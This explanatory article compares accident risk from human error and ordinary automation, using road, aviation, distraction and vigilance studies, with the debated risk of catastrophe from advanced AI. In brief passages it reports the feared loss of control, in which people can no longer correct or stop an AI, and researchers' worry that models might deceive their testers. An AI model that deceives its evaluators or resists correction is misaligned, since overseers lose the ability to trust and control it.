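# Accidents from human error and ordinary automation compared with the risks of advanced AI

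## What is being compared and what the dispute is about

Road crashes and aviation accidents kill people every year, and governments publish the figures. Investigators attribute many of these deaths to human error, such as a driver looking away from the road, a pilot misreading an instrument, or someone no longer checking a machine they are supposed to supervise. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning general-purpose systems at or beyond today's frontier, has caused no comparable toll, but some researchers think it could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Since 2023, scientists, companies, campaigners and politicians have argued in public about how much attention and money that possibility deserves compared with harms happening now.

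People in this debate often compare AI with aeroplanes. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, reporters asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still did not know how to make it safe.

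The warning understandably alarmed people. But a safety chief at Boeing giving a similar warning about an aeroplane would draw on tests of parts and the record of earlier aircraft over millions of flights. AI has no comparable record, and Hubinger was giving a judgement. Axios noted that inside a laboratory, a 10% "p(doom)" (slang for the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. A good part of the dispute is over whether that should make anyone less worried.

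### Three classes of risk

The comparison covers human error without automation, people working with ordinary automation, and advanced AI.

Human error includes driving while distracted by a phone, but also decisions that groups of people make far from the controls. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, retells the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the elastic seals in the booster rockets, advised against launching because cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected to this advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died.

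Ordinary automation means machines that do one bounded job, such as autopilots, driver assistance and driverless cars, often with a person watching them. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, provides the standard vocabulary for cars, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the human must keep watching and be ready to take over. At Level 3, the awkward case, the car drives itself until it asks the person to take over. At Level 4, the system does all the driving without human supervision, but only within set conditions; the usual example is a robotaxi confined to part of one city. According to a plain-language chart from SAE International (2021), such a feature will not operate unless all the required conditions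 are met.

Under the SAE International standard, the level of driving automation belongs to whichever feature is running, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 in a side street. A person's role depends on the system's design, whatever the person is actually doing. Someone who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control holds the speed is still the driver. This rule is reasonable for engineers, but it means that two investigators can disagree about how to classify the same crash, since one sees an inattentive human and the other sees a machine that made inattention easy.

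Advanced AI differs from ordinary automation in the range of tasks it can perform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A driverless car may use a lot of machine learning, but it only drives. A general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions and, as an AI agent, take actions with tools such as websites and programs.

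In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, lists the serious risks of AI as loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests, most resembles an accident. Misuse is a crime, so it is hard to compare with a car crash. Either loss of control or misuse could in principle be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects.

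The same systems also fail in ordinary ways. A summary of the expert review by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes invented facts, flawed code and misleading medical advice, and classes these with the "hypothesized" loss of control as malfunctions. Present harms and feared ones therefore can't be neatly attributed to different machines.

### Hazard, probability, severity and exposure

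A hazard is anything that can do harm. Probability is the chance that it does so during a given amount of activity, severity is how bad the result would be, and exposure is how much of the activity takes place. Price's rough estimate for commercial flying illustrates these terms. He assumes about 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year. That makes some 36 million flights a year and one accident in roughly 12 million, which he rounds to one in 10 million. The hazard is a loaded aircraft at speed, the probability of a serious accident is about one in 10 million per flight, and the severity might be a few hundred lives.

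Accidents divided by flights is an exposure rate, and it can move in the opposite direction to the number of accidents. If airlines flew half as often the next year and had two serious accidents, there would be fewer accidents, but flying would be more dangerous, at one accident in about 9 million flights. Road safety statistics work the same way, using distance travelled instead of flights.

Multiplying probability by severity gives expected deaths. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses this to explain why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had just received a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, when he announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability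 of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is correct, since eight million is about a thousandth of everyone alive, but the figure is an average over possible outcomes. On those numbers, the work would almost certainly make no difference, with a very small chance of saving everybody. Gowers says that he does not really know how worried to be.

Writers on risk use "exposure" in different senses. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, a sceptical blog post, defines risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability, where exposure is the value of whatever the hazard could harm and vulnerability is how badly the hazard would harm it. On that definition, the exposure to AI is at most every human life after some date. He objects that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard that might kill everyone.

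Exposure, in the road-safety sense, is similarly hard to define for advanced AI. Aviation risk can be measured per flight and road risk per mile, but it is not obvious whether AI risk should be measured per year, per new model or in some other unit. Price proposes one in 10 million as a "very crude upper bound" on an acceptable level of risk for species-threatening AI. The bound is crude because a passenger takes that chance on each flight, while humanity would take the AI risk perhaps only once.

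### The positions and who holds them

Some people hold that present harms should come first. Price quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had argued much the same that May. More recent statements include *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch, and *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a Brookings commentary arguing that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks. Many who hold this view, including the ethicists in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, also make the distraction claim, that attention to catastrophe takes attention or resources from harms happening now.

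Others hold that catastrophic AI risk deserves priority. Their best-known text is a one-sentence statement signed by leading AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and by the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The warnings of September 2026 were blunter. Besides Coxon and Hubinger, Axios quoted Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board and who expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment becomes more robust. Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly.

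Others think we don't have to choose between the two kinds of risk. Price, who replied to *Nature* with Connelly in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), asks why we shouldn't care about both and the connections between them. Brauner and Chan (2023) made a similar point in *Time*, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, want the field to include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether from biased software or AI-enabled terrorism, and to judge each project on its merits.

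These camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. The 2023 statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI "alongside" other large-scale risks, not above them. AlgorithmWatch says that it takes long-term risks seriously, but it objects to multiplying a small probability of extinction by an almost endless line of future generations, because no present harm can then weigh as much. It argues that telling everyone to care about both settles nothing if one side counts that way.

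Price makes his case without counting future generations. His principle, "big bang, low bar", is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we may ignore it, and he thinks losing the eight billion people alive today would be bad enough. He grants that money and time are limited. He also considers the objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, that a sufficiently dreadful story could then block any project. He answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are very far from tiny. I think this answer is the weakest part of the argument, or at least the part it depends on most, because those claimed probabilities are the evidence AlgorithmWatch distrusts.

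The Brookings commentary has a different weakness. Much of its case for waiting rested on slow progress. In July 2025 it found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. By September 2026 Amodei was writing that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2025. He is not a neutral source, since he runs one of the companies concerned, but the commentary's premise can no longer be taken for granted. The AlgorithmWatch paper does not depend on progress being slow.

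*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to that year's statement, argued separately that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It said that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe us all out, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once.

Some people reject the terms of the argument. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), sees centralised control of AI as the biggest danger. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental doom-saying, argues that new risks usually look much more like old ones than either side admits.

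When these writers say "present harms", they mostly mean harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, election misinformation and the conditions of the workers who train the systems. They are not writing about accidents that involve no automation, such as a crash caused by a tired driver. Their argument also applies to road deaths, and in one respect it is stronger there, because road deaths are much easier to count than discrimination.

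### Why the comparison is hard

The evidence comes in several kinds. Counts are tallies of crashes and deaths, which analysts compare with miles or flights. Experiments measure how well people pay attention or supervise a machine under controlled conditions. Accident investigations reconstruct one event in detail. Tests of AI systems measure what a model can do and whether it behaves harmfully. In some of these tests, called red-teaming, testers act as ill-intentioned users. Incidents are cases in which a system actually did something its operators did not want. Theoretical work derives possible failures from how systems work. Forecasts are the probabilities people give when asked.

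Estimates of the risk from human error and ordinary automation rest mostly on counts of past accidents. No AI catastrophe has happened, so estimates of that risk rest entirely on tests, incidents, theory and forecasts. AlgorithmWatch distinguishes the frequency of an outcome over repeated trials from a poll of experts about an unprecedented event, and argues that a calculation treating them as the same kind of probability has false precision.

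Price thinks the difference is one of degree, and cites *Challenger* as evidence. There were no large statistical trials of shuttle launches either. NASA's managers told the commission of inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100 launches. People still had to decide whether to launch. Price's point seems right as far as it goes, because the example shows that decisions cannot always wait for failure counts. But it also shows that without them, informed people's estimates can differ a thousandfold, even for a machine that has already flown.

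Harding and Kirk-Giannini report a common worry among researchers that watching how a model behaves will not give strong enough guarantees of safety once models act more independently and might deceive the people testing them. Crash statistics have many faults, but they don't have this problem, because cars don't try to appear safe.

Policymakers face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm.

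The probability of an AI catastrophe may also not be a fixed quantity that can be estimated. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the size of the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. Road risk also depends on people's choices, but on the roads the next year's figures show whether those choices worked.

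## Road and air deaths, and how many are put down to human error

Road deaths in the United States fell in 2025 for the fourth year running. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, puts the total at 36,640, down 6.7% from 39,254 in 2024. Americans drove slightly more than the year before, so the death rate fell faster than the number of deaths, from 1.19 to 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. In a population of about 342 million, an average resident's chance of dying on the road in 2025 was about 1 in 9,300. Over eighty years at that rate, the chance is a little under 1%.

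Deaths kept falling in 2026. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (July 2026) gives 7,770 deaths for the first quarter, a rate of 0.99. The agency's November release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, estimates 16,750 deaths for the first six months, a rate of 1.02. It also reports that second-quarter deaths fell by only 0.2%, so NHTSA must have lowered its first-quarter estimate to about 7,700. A revision of less than 1% is normal for these figures. The agency projects the total from early state reports, based on how such reports compared with the final census of fatal crashes in past years.

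The census counts a death if it occurs within 30 days of a crash involving a motor vehicle on a public road. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, also counts deaths in driveways and car parks, and deaths up to a year after the crash. Under this wider definition, it put the total for the same six months at 18,460 deaths, according to Land Line's *Traffic fatalities fall, but some states buck the trend* (2026), about 10% more than the government's figure.

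World totals are much less certain. The World Health Organization (WHO) put road deaths at 1.16 million in 2025, or about one person in 7,000 (*Road deaths fall by 21% globally*, 2026). The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper, reported 1.34 million deaths in 2023 from the Global Burden of Disease study, a large academic project that estimates deaths from every cause. The two figures are for different years, but the gap of 180,000 is about five times the American toll. Many countries don't register every death, and both groups use statistical models to fill in what is missing. The 21% fall in the WHO title is in deaths per head. The number of deaths fell by 9% between 2011 and 2025, while the world's population grew, according to *WHO new data* from iRAP, a road-assessment charity.

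Far fewer people die in airline accidents than on the roads. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, counted 387 deaths in 2025 on about 38 million scheduled flights carrying nearly 5 billion passengers. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 394 deaths on board, and its *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) adds 35 people killed on the ground or in other aircraft, for a total of 429. Most of the deaths in each total came from the crash of an Air India flight in Ahmedabad in June, which killed 260 people, 19 of them on the ground.

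The two organisations even disagree about whether fatal accidents rose or fell. ICAO recorded four, down from ten in 2024, and announced a 60% fall in the rate. IATA recorded eight, up from seven. The difference is probably because ICAO counts only scheduled services, while IATA also includes charter and some other flights. Huw Price's rounded figure of one serious accident in 10 million flights is about right by ICAO's count (one in 9.5 million), but by IATA's count fatal accidents are twice as frequent.

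### Comparing a drive with a flight

ICAO publishes deaths per passenger and NHTSA publishes deaths per vehicle mile, so the 2025 comparison below assumes that an average airline passenger flies 1,100 miles, an average car carries one and a half people, and an ordinary drive is ten miles long.

| | US roads | Airlines worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 36,640 | 387 |
| Deaths per 100 million miles travelled by a person | about 0.73 | about 0.007 |
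| Deaths per billion trips by a person | about 73 | 78 |

Driving was about a hundred times as deadly per mile as flying, but a ten-mile drive was as deadly as one flight.

Both results are correct, but they suit different decisions. The risk of dying on a journey from New York to Chicago, about 800 miles by road, is roughly 1 in 170,000 by car and 1 in 13 million by air, which makes the car about 75 times as dangerous. The per-trip figure is more useful for comparing a flight with a drive to the shops and back. The per-mile figure also makes long flights look safer. According to IATA, the most common accidents in 2025 were tail strikes, landing gear failures, runway excursions and damage on the ground, and a 3,000-mile flight has one take-off and one landing, the same as a 300-mile flight.

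The comparison is also rough because it sets American roads against the world's airlines, and because more than a fifth of the Americans who die on the road are outside a vehicle, mostly on foot. But no reasonable adjustment for these differences would eliminate the hundredfold gap in deaths per mile or create a large gap per trip.

### Distraction and what police write down

NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) reports that 3,208 people were killed in 2024 in crashes involving at least one distracted driver, 8% of that year's road deaths. Of these, 437 died in crashes involving a driver using a mobile phone.

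These numbers come from police crash reports, and an officer who arrives after a crash can't see what the driver was doing before it. Drivers who survive have reasons not to admit to texting, and those who die can't be interviewed. Some police forms have a box for distraction, while others leave the officer to decide whether to mention it in the narrative. When a form has no box, or the officer leaves it blank, coders enter "not reported" and the crash is left out of the distraction total, just as if the driver had been paying attention.

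NHTSA warns of underreporting in some states and overreporting in others, while many campaigners call the figure an undercount. NHTSA also cites an estimate by its own economists, Blincoe and colleagues, who used video of drivers instead of police reports and attributed 29% of all crashes to distraction. On that basis, they put the 2019 toll at 10,546 deaths, more than three times the number derived from police reports in a typical year.

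The estimate of 10,546 deaths is almost exactly 29% of the 2019 total, so the economists seem to have taken a share measured across crashes of every severity, most of them minor, and applied it to deaths. Drink and speed probably matter more in fatal crashes than in minor ones. The police figure is very likely too low, but the true number could be well short of 10,000.

Other kinds of bad driving are involved in larger shares of road deaths, according to official figures. Land Line reported, citing National Safety Council data for 2024, that 30% of road deaths involved an alcohol-impaired driver and 29% involved speeding. These shares can't be added together, because a death involving a drunk driver who was speeding while looking at a phone is counted in all of them.

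### Where the 94 percent came from

From July 2005 to December 2007, NHTSA's National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey studied what happens just before a crash. Investigators tried to reach crashes while the police and at least one of the vehicles were still there. They examined the road and the cars and interviewed drivers and witnesses at the scene. The survey covered only crashes that happened between 6 a.m. and midnight and were serious enough that an ambulance was sent and a car was towed away. The final sample of 5,470 crashes was weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide.

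For each crash, the investigators identified the event that made a collision imminent, such as a car crossing the centre line, and chose one "critical reason", the immediate reason for that event. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (Singh, 2015) reports that they assigned this reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2%, to the road or the weather in 2%, and to something unknown in 2%.

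He then divided the crashes assigned to drivers by type of error. Recognition errors, where the driver failed to notice something through inattention, distraction or not looking properly, made up 41%. Decision errors, such as going too fast for a bend or misjudging a gap in traffic, made up 33%. Performance errors, such as oversteering, made up 11%. Another 7% were mostly cases of drivers falling asleep, and 8% were other kinds of error.

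The method allows only one critical reason per crash, which has a large effect on the result. Suppose a driver takes a sharp bend at 50 miles an hour on a wet night. The road has no warning sign, its surface is worn smooth, and there is no barrier in front of the trees beside it. An investigator would note the road's condition, but the critical reason would be that the driver went too fast for the curve. Singh explained that the critical reason is often the last failure in a chain of events and should not be read as the cause of the crash or as assigning fault.

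An older study, *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (Treat and colleagues, 1979), allowed each crash to have several causes. Specialists examined 420 crashes in Indiana in depth and found human factors to be a definite or probable cause in about 93% of them, environmental factors in about 34% and vehicle factors in about 13%. The shares add up to 140% because many crashes had more than one cause. The human share is practically the same as in the later survey, but the road looks much more important.

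The US Department of Transportation's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) left out Singh's warning when it tied 94% of crashes to "a human choice or error". Companies developing self-driving cars also left it out when they cited the figure as a reason to replace the driver. The figure doesn't show that machines could prevent 94% of crashes. A crash may happen only because a driver was careless and a junction was badly designed, in which case fixing either would prevent it, and a machine that takes over from the driver can make mistakes of its own.

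In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, told the Associated Press that the government should stop using the statistic. She called it dangerous because it relieves everyone else of responsibility for safety, including the Department of Transportation. If drivers cause nearly all crashes, then engineers, carmakers and the people who set speed limits have little to answer for. She objected more to how officials use the number than to how investigators coded crashes.

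### The Safe System approach

The same month, the Department of Transportation adopted the approach that Homendy wanted. Its *National Roadway Safety Strategy* (2022) is built on the Safe System approach, which grew out of Swedish and Dutch road policy in the 1990s. The approach starts from the facts that people will always make mistakes and that a human body can survive only so much force. Designers should therefore arrange roads, vehicles and speeds so that an ordinary mistake doesn't kill anyone, and should provide several layers of protection in case one fails.

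Roundabouts are the standard example of road design that reduces the harm from drivers' mistakes. At a crossroads, a driver who misses a red light can hit another car side-on at full speed. At a roundabout, the same driver is moving slowly and will probably hit the other car at a shallow angle. *Safety Effect of Roundabout Conversions in the United States* (Persaud and colleagues, 2001) compared crashes before and after 23 intersections were converted to roundabouts, and estimated that injury crashes fell by about 80%, although the drivers had not become more careful.

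Death rates also vary between places by more than differences in carefulness could plausibly explain. NHTSA estimates that in 2025 Massachusetts had 0.57 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles and Mississippi had 1.52. According to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026), low- and middle-income countries have 92% of road deaths but only about 60% of the world's vehicles, which is nearly eight times as many deaths per vehicle as in rich countries. More than half of the people killed on the world's roads are pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and drivers don't control whether these road users have a pavement or a separate lane.

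Despite the dispute over the 94% figure, driver behaviour still matters, and American figures from the pandemic are good evidence of it. Between the second quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, the road death rate rose from 1.09 to 1.43 per 100 million miles. The country's roads and cars barely changed in that time, but traffic fell, people drove faster, and the mix of drivers changed. Supporters of the Safe System approach can accept this, since emptier roads let people drive at speeds that the roads had always permitted.

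### Cameras in cars

The most direct way to learn what drivers do before crashes is to film them. In naturalistic studies, participants make their usual journeys with cameras and sensors in the car.

In *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (2006), Dingus and colleagues at Virginia Tech followed 100 cars around Washington, DC, for about a year and some two million miles. They recorded 82 crashes, only 15 of which were reported to the police, and 761 near-crashes. The driver was inattentive in some way during the three seconds before nearly 80% of the crashes and 65% of the near-crashes.

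A figure like that 80% is little evidence that inattention is dangerous, because if drivers are inattentive most of the time, they will also be inattentive before most crashes. *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer and colleagues, 2006) therefore compared film of crashes and near-crashes with 20,000 randomly chosen snippets of ordinary driving. It reported the difference as odds ratios, meaning the odds of finding a behaviour before a crash or near-crash divided by the odds of finding it in ordinary driving. A ratio of 1 means no association. The ratio was between 4 and 6 for drowsy driving and about 3 for complicated tasks such as dialling or reading. For talking on a hand-held phone it was about 1.3, too close to 1 to rule out chance.

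The 100-car sample had so few crashes that its analysts had to pool them with near-crashes. A decade later, *Driver Crash Risk Factors and Prevalence Evaluation Using Naturalistic Driving Data* (Dingus, Guo and colleagues, 2016) had enough crashes to analyse them alone. It used a national study with more than 3,500 drivers and 35 million miles of recorded driving, and analysed 905 crashes that caused injury or damage. Driver error, impairment, fatigue or distraction was present in almost 90% of them.

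The study's figures for distraction show why crashes need to be compared with ordinary driving. Drivers were visibly distracted in 68% of the crashes, but they were also distracted about 52% of the time in ordinary driving. The odds of distraction were 68 to 32 before a crash and 52 to 48 otherwise, which gives an odds ratio of about 2. If that association is entirely causal, removing all distraction would prevent about half of the crashes in which it appears, or a third of all crashes. The study's own estimate was 36%, which is a very large number of crashes but only about half of the 68% that involved distraction.

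Some distractions were much more dangerous than average. Using a hand-held phone in any way had an odds ratio of 3.6, texting 6.1 and dialling 12.2. Driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs had a ratio of about 36, but cameras recorded it in fewer than one in a thousand moments of ordinary driving. The total harm from a behaviour depends on both how dangerous it is and how often people do it, so a common, mild distraction can do more harm than a rare, reckless behaviour.

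Owens, Dingus and colleagues (2018) applied the same method to fatigue in *Prevalence of Drowsy Driving Crashes*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. They measured how long drivers' eyelids had been closed in the minutes before about 700 crashes, and found drowsiness in roughly 9% of them. Official figures based on police reports were 1% to 2%. As with distraction, police reports undercount drowsiness because the officer arrives after the crash, when the driver is wide awake.

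Naturalistic studies can't settle what share of deaths distraction causes, because the crashes they film are mostly minor and the drivers are volunteers who know about the cameras. The studies do confirm the causation survey's finding that drivers' failings are present in about nine crashes in ten. But they share the survey's limitation, since a camera pointed at a driver will record a driver's mistake far more often than a missing sign. The next section describes experiments, which can test more directly what distraction does to people.

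### Pilot error

The aviation equivalent of the 94% is the claim that pilots cause 70% or 80% of accidents. Wiegmann and Shappell (2003), in *A Human Error Approach to Aviation Accident Analysis*, gave that range for accidents in which human error plays at least some part, including errors by people other than pilots, such as mechanics, controllers and supervisors. The range is easily misreported as the share of accidents that pilots cause.

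Researchers who counted only pilots' errors found much lower shares. Baker and colleagues (2008), in *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps*, reviewed investigators' reports on 558 mishaps involving US airlines between 1983 and 2002. The share involving pilot error fell from 42% in the first five years to 25% in the last five. The sample included many events that no pilot could have caused, such as injuries on the ground, which lowered the share. Competent researchers can therefore report "pilot error" shares of 25% or 80%, depending on whose errors they count and which events they include.

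Organizations that classify accidents also disagree about what happened. ICAO attributed nearly a third of the fatal accidents in its high-risk categories in 2025 to loss of control in flight, when pilots can no longer control the aircraft. IATA recorded no such accident that year and presented this as an achievement. The two bodies cover different flights, but the one accident that could explain the difference must either be missing from IATA's data or be classified differently there.

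The causes of many air accidents are not public. IATA found that investigators had published no final report on 37% of the accidents between 2019 and 2023. In Africa, the region with the highest accident rate, states had completed only 19% of their reports. IATA puts accidents it can't classify in a category called "other end state", which held more deaths than any other category between 2021 and 2025. Any worldwide percentage for pilot error is therefore based on the better-documented accidents, which happened disproportionately in richer countries with stronger regulators.

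Airline flying also already resembles the Safe System approach, with two pilots, checklists, controllers and warning devices to catch mistakes. When all of these fail together, someone has usually made an error, but identifying who made the last one does little to explain why the safeguards failed to catch it.

### Would removing human error remove the crashes?

Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, tested the promise implied by the 94% claim. In *What Humanlike Errors Do Autonomous Vehicles Need to Avoid to Maximize Safety?*, they re-examined more than 5,000 crashes from the causation survey. They agreed that driver error was the final failure in more than nine out of ten, then asked which of those errors a self-driving car would avoid simply because it sees well and never gets tired or drunk.

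Failures of sensing and perceiving alone, such as distraction or poor visibility, caused 24% of the crashes studied. Incapacitation through drink, drugs, illness or sleep accounted for another 10%. Together these make up about a third of crashes, which automated cars could avoid entirely only if their sensors never failed. The remaining crashes involved other mistakes, such as wrongly predicting what another driver would do, driving too fast for the conditions or braking badly. An automated car with perfect perception could still make all of these mistakes, especially if its owner wanted to travel quickly.

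Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a coalition that includes companies developing self-driving cars, objected that nobody would design such a car to speed or make illegal manoeuvres. It argued that if crashes with those causes are counted as preventable, the preventable share in the study's data is about 72%.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Mueller and her colleagues argued that preventing more than a third of crashes would depend on developers programming self-driving cars to put safety ahead of passengers' preferences, which is close to what the coalition said its members intended to do. Both sides also relied on crashes from before most drivers owned a smartphone and before electronic stability control became compulsory in new American cars. Driverless cars have since covered enough miles for analysts to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers, which is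 better evidence than either calculation. But the study did show that 94% was never a forecast of what automation would achieve, because estimates of the share of crashes prevented range from one third to nearly three quarters even with the same crash data, depending on what one assumes about the cars.

### What counting can and cannot show

Road deaths are unusually well suited to counting because fatal crashes are frequent, largely independent of one another, and similar in number from year to year. In 2024, about 36,300 crashes killed 39,254 people. If crashes are independent, chance alone typically moves their yearly number by about its square root, which here is around 190, or half of one per cent. Road deaths fell by about 2,600 in 2025. Chance can't explain a drop that large, but the count alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

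By the same rule, most yearly changes in airline accidents are meaningless. The square root of eight is nearly three, so IATA's rise from seven to eight fatal accidents is well within what chance would produce, and even ICAO's fall from ten to four could be mostly luck. This is why IATA monitors safety with five-year averages. The rule also depends on accidents being independent. One tired driver in Ohio doesn't make a driver in Texas tired, but a fault in software shared by a million cars could make them all fail in the same week, and the previous year's total would give no warning.

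When an event has not happened in a given number of trials, statisticians often use the "rule of three". At the usual 95% confidence level, the event's probability per trial could still be as high as three divided by the number of trials. From February 2009 until January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person. American airlines made about 150 million flights in that time, which was strong evidence that such a crash was very unlikely on any one flight, but not that one would never happen. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that aircraft and helicopters had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically near the airport 85 times in a little over three years. Officials could have learned more from those near misses than from the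 absence of deaths.

General-purpose AI has been in mass use for only about four years, without a catastrophe. If each year counts as one trial, even a 50% yearly chance of catastrophe would leave about a 6% chance of four years without one, so the record rules out almost nothing. The years aren't comparable trials either, because the systems released in 2026 can do far more than those of 2022. Four years without a catastrophe would be expected if the yearly risk were one in a billion, and would still be quite likely if it were one in ten.

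## Experiments on attention and on people supervising machines

Crash reports and cameras can show that a driver was looking away before a crash, but not how much better the same driver would have done without the distraction. Experimenters can measure this difference because they choose the conditions. Since the Second World War, psychologists have run such experiments on people doing a task and on people watching a machine do it.

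### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching a screen for blips from German submarines. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed, despite extensive training and strong reasons to pay attention. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

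In Mackworth's "Clock Test", a pointer moved around a blank dial in one-second steps and occasionally took a double step, which the participant had to report. A two-hour session had 48 double steps among about 7,200 movements. Accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then declined more slowly. Later experimenters found the same pattern, called the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. The decline usually ends within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

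The size of the decline depends on the task. People detect sounds more reliably than lights, and they do better when signals are strong, long or frequent. They do worse when many uneventful things go past quickly.

People also miss signals for reasons other than tiredness. Over a session, they often start to want stronger evidence before reporting anything, while their ability to tell signals from non-signals stays the same. This can be rational. About one movement in 150 on Mackworth's clock was a double step. If a false alarm is as bad as a miss, an ideal observer should report a double step only when what they saw is about 150 times more likely to come from a double step than from an ordinary one. Participants who learn how rare the signals are will report fewer of them, however awake they are. But missing a submarine is far worse than raising a false alarm, so a radar operator who becomes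 equally cautious is making a mistake.

### Driving while talking on the phone

Drivers, by contrast, usually fail because they are doing something else at the same time. In *Driven to Distraction*, Strayer and Johnston (2001) asked 48 students to follow a moving target on a screen with a joystick and press a brake button whenever the target flashed red. Some talked on a phone during the task, and others listened to the radio. The phone users missed more than twice as many red lights as they did without a conversation, and reacted more slowly to those they saw. Neither the radio nor an audiobook in a follow-up test had these effects, even though the students had to answer questions about the audiobook afterwards.

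Students with a hands-free phone did as badly as those holding one, so holding the phone did not explain their poor performance. In a second experiment, repeating words heard over the phone did not reliably worsen students' tracking, although there was a slight trend that way. Their tracking became clearly worse, especially on a difficult course, when they had to think of a new word beginning with the last letter of the one they heard. The psychologists concluded that conversation draws attention away from the road, which makes laws that ban only hand-held phones seem inadequate. They did not deny that dialling and handling a phone also do harm.

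Strayer, Drews and Crouch (2006), in *A Comparison of the Cell Phone Driver and the Drunk Driver*, used a realistic driving simulator. Forty adults followed a car that braked at random intervals. They drove normally, while talking on handheld and hands-free phones, and with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08%, the legal limit in most American states. They took 777 milliseconds to brake when driving normally and 849 when talking, which is 9% longer. At their speed, the car travelled about six feet further in that extra time. They had three collisions while talking on the phone and none when driving normally or drunk. When drunk, they reacted as fast as usual but followed more closely and braked 23% harder.

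The researchers concluded that the impairment from phone use "can be as profound as" that from drink. This does not show that a phone call is as dangerous as drunk driving. There were only three collisions, and participants drove for twice as long on the phone as in either of the other conditions. The filmed studies of real driving found a very strong association between crashes and alcohol or drugs, but little or none between crashes and just talking on the phone. Real drivers can choose to make calls on easy roads, whereas in the simulator the call came regardless. Participants also partly compensated for talking by leaving slightly more space ahead, but followed more closely when drunk.

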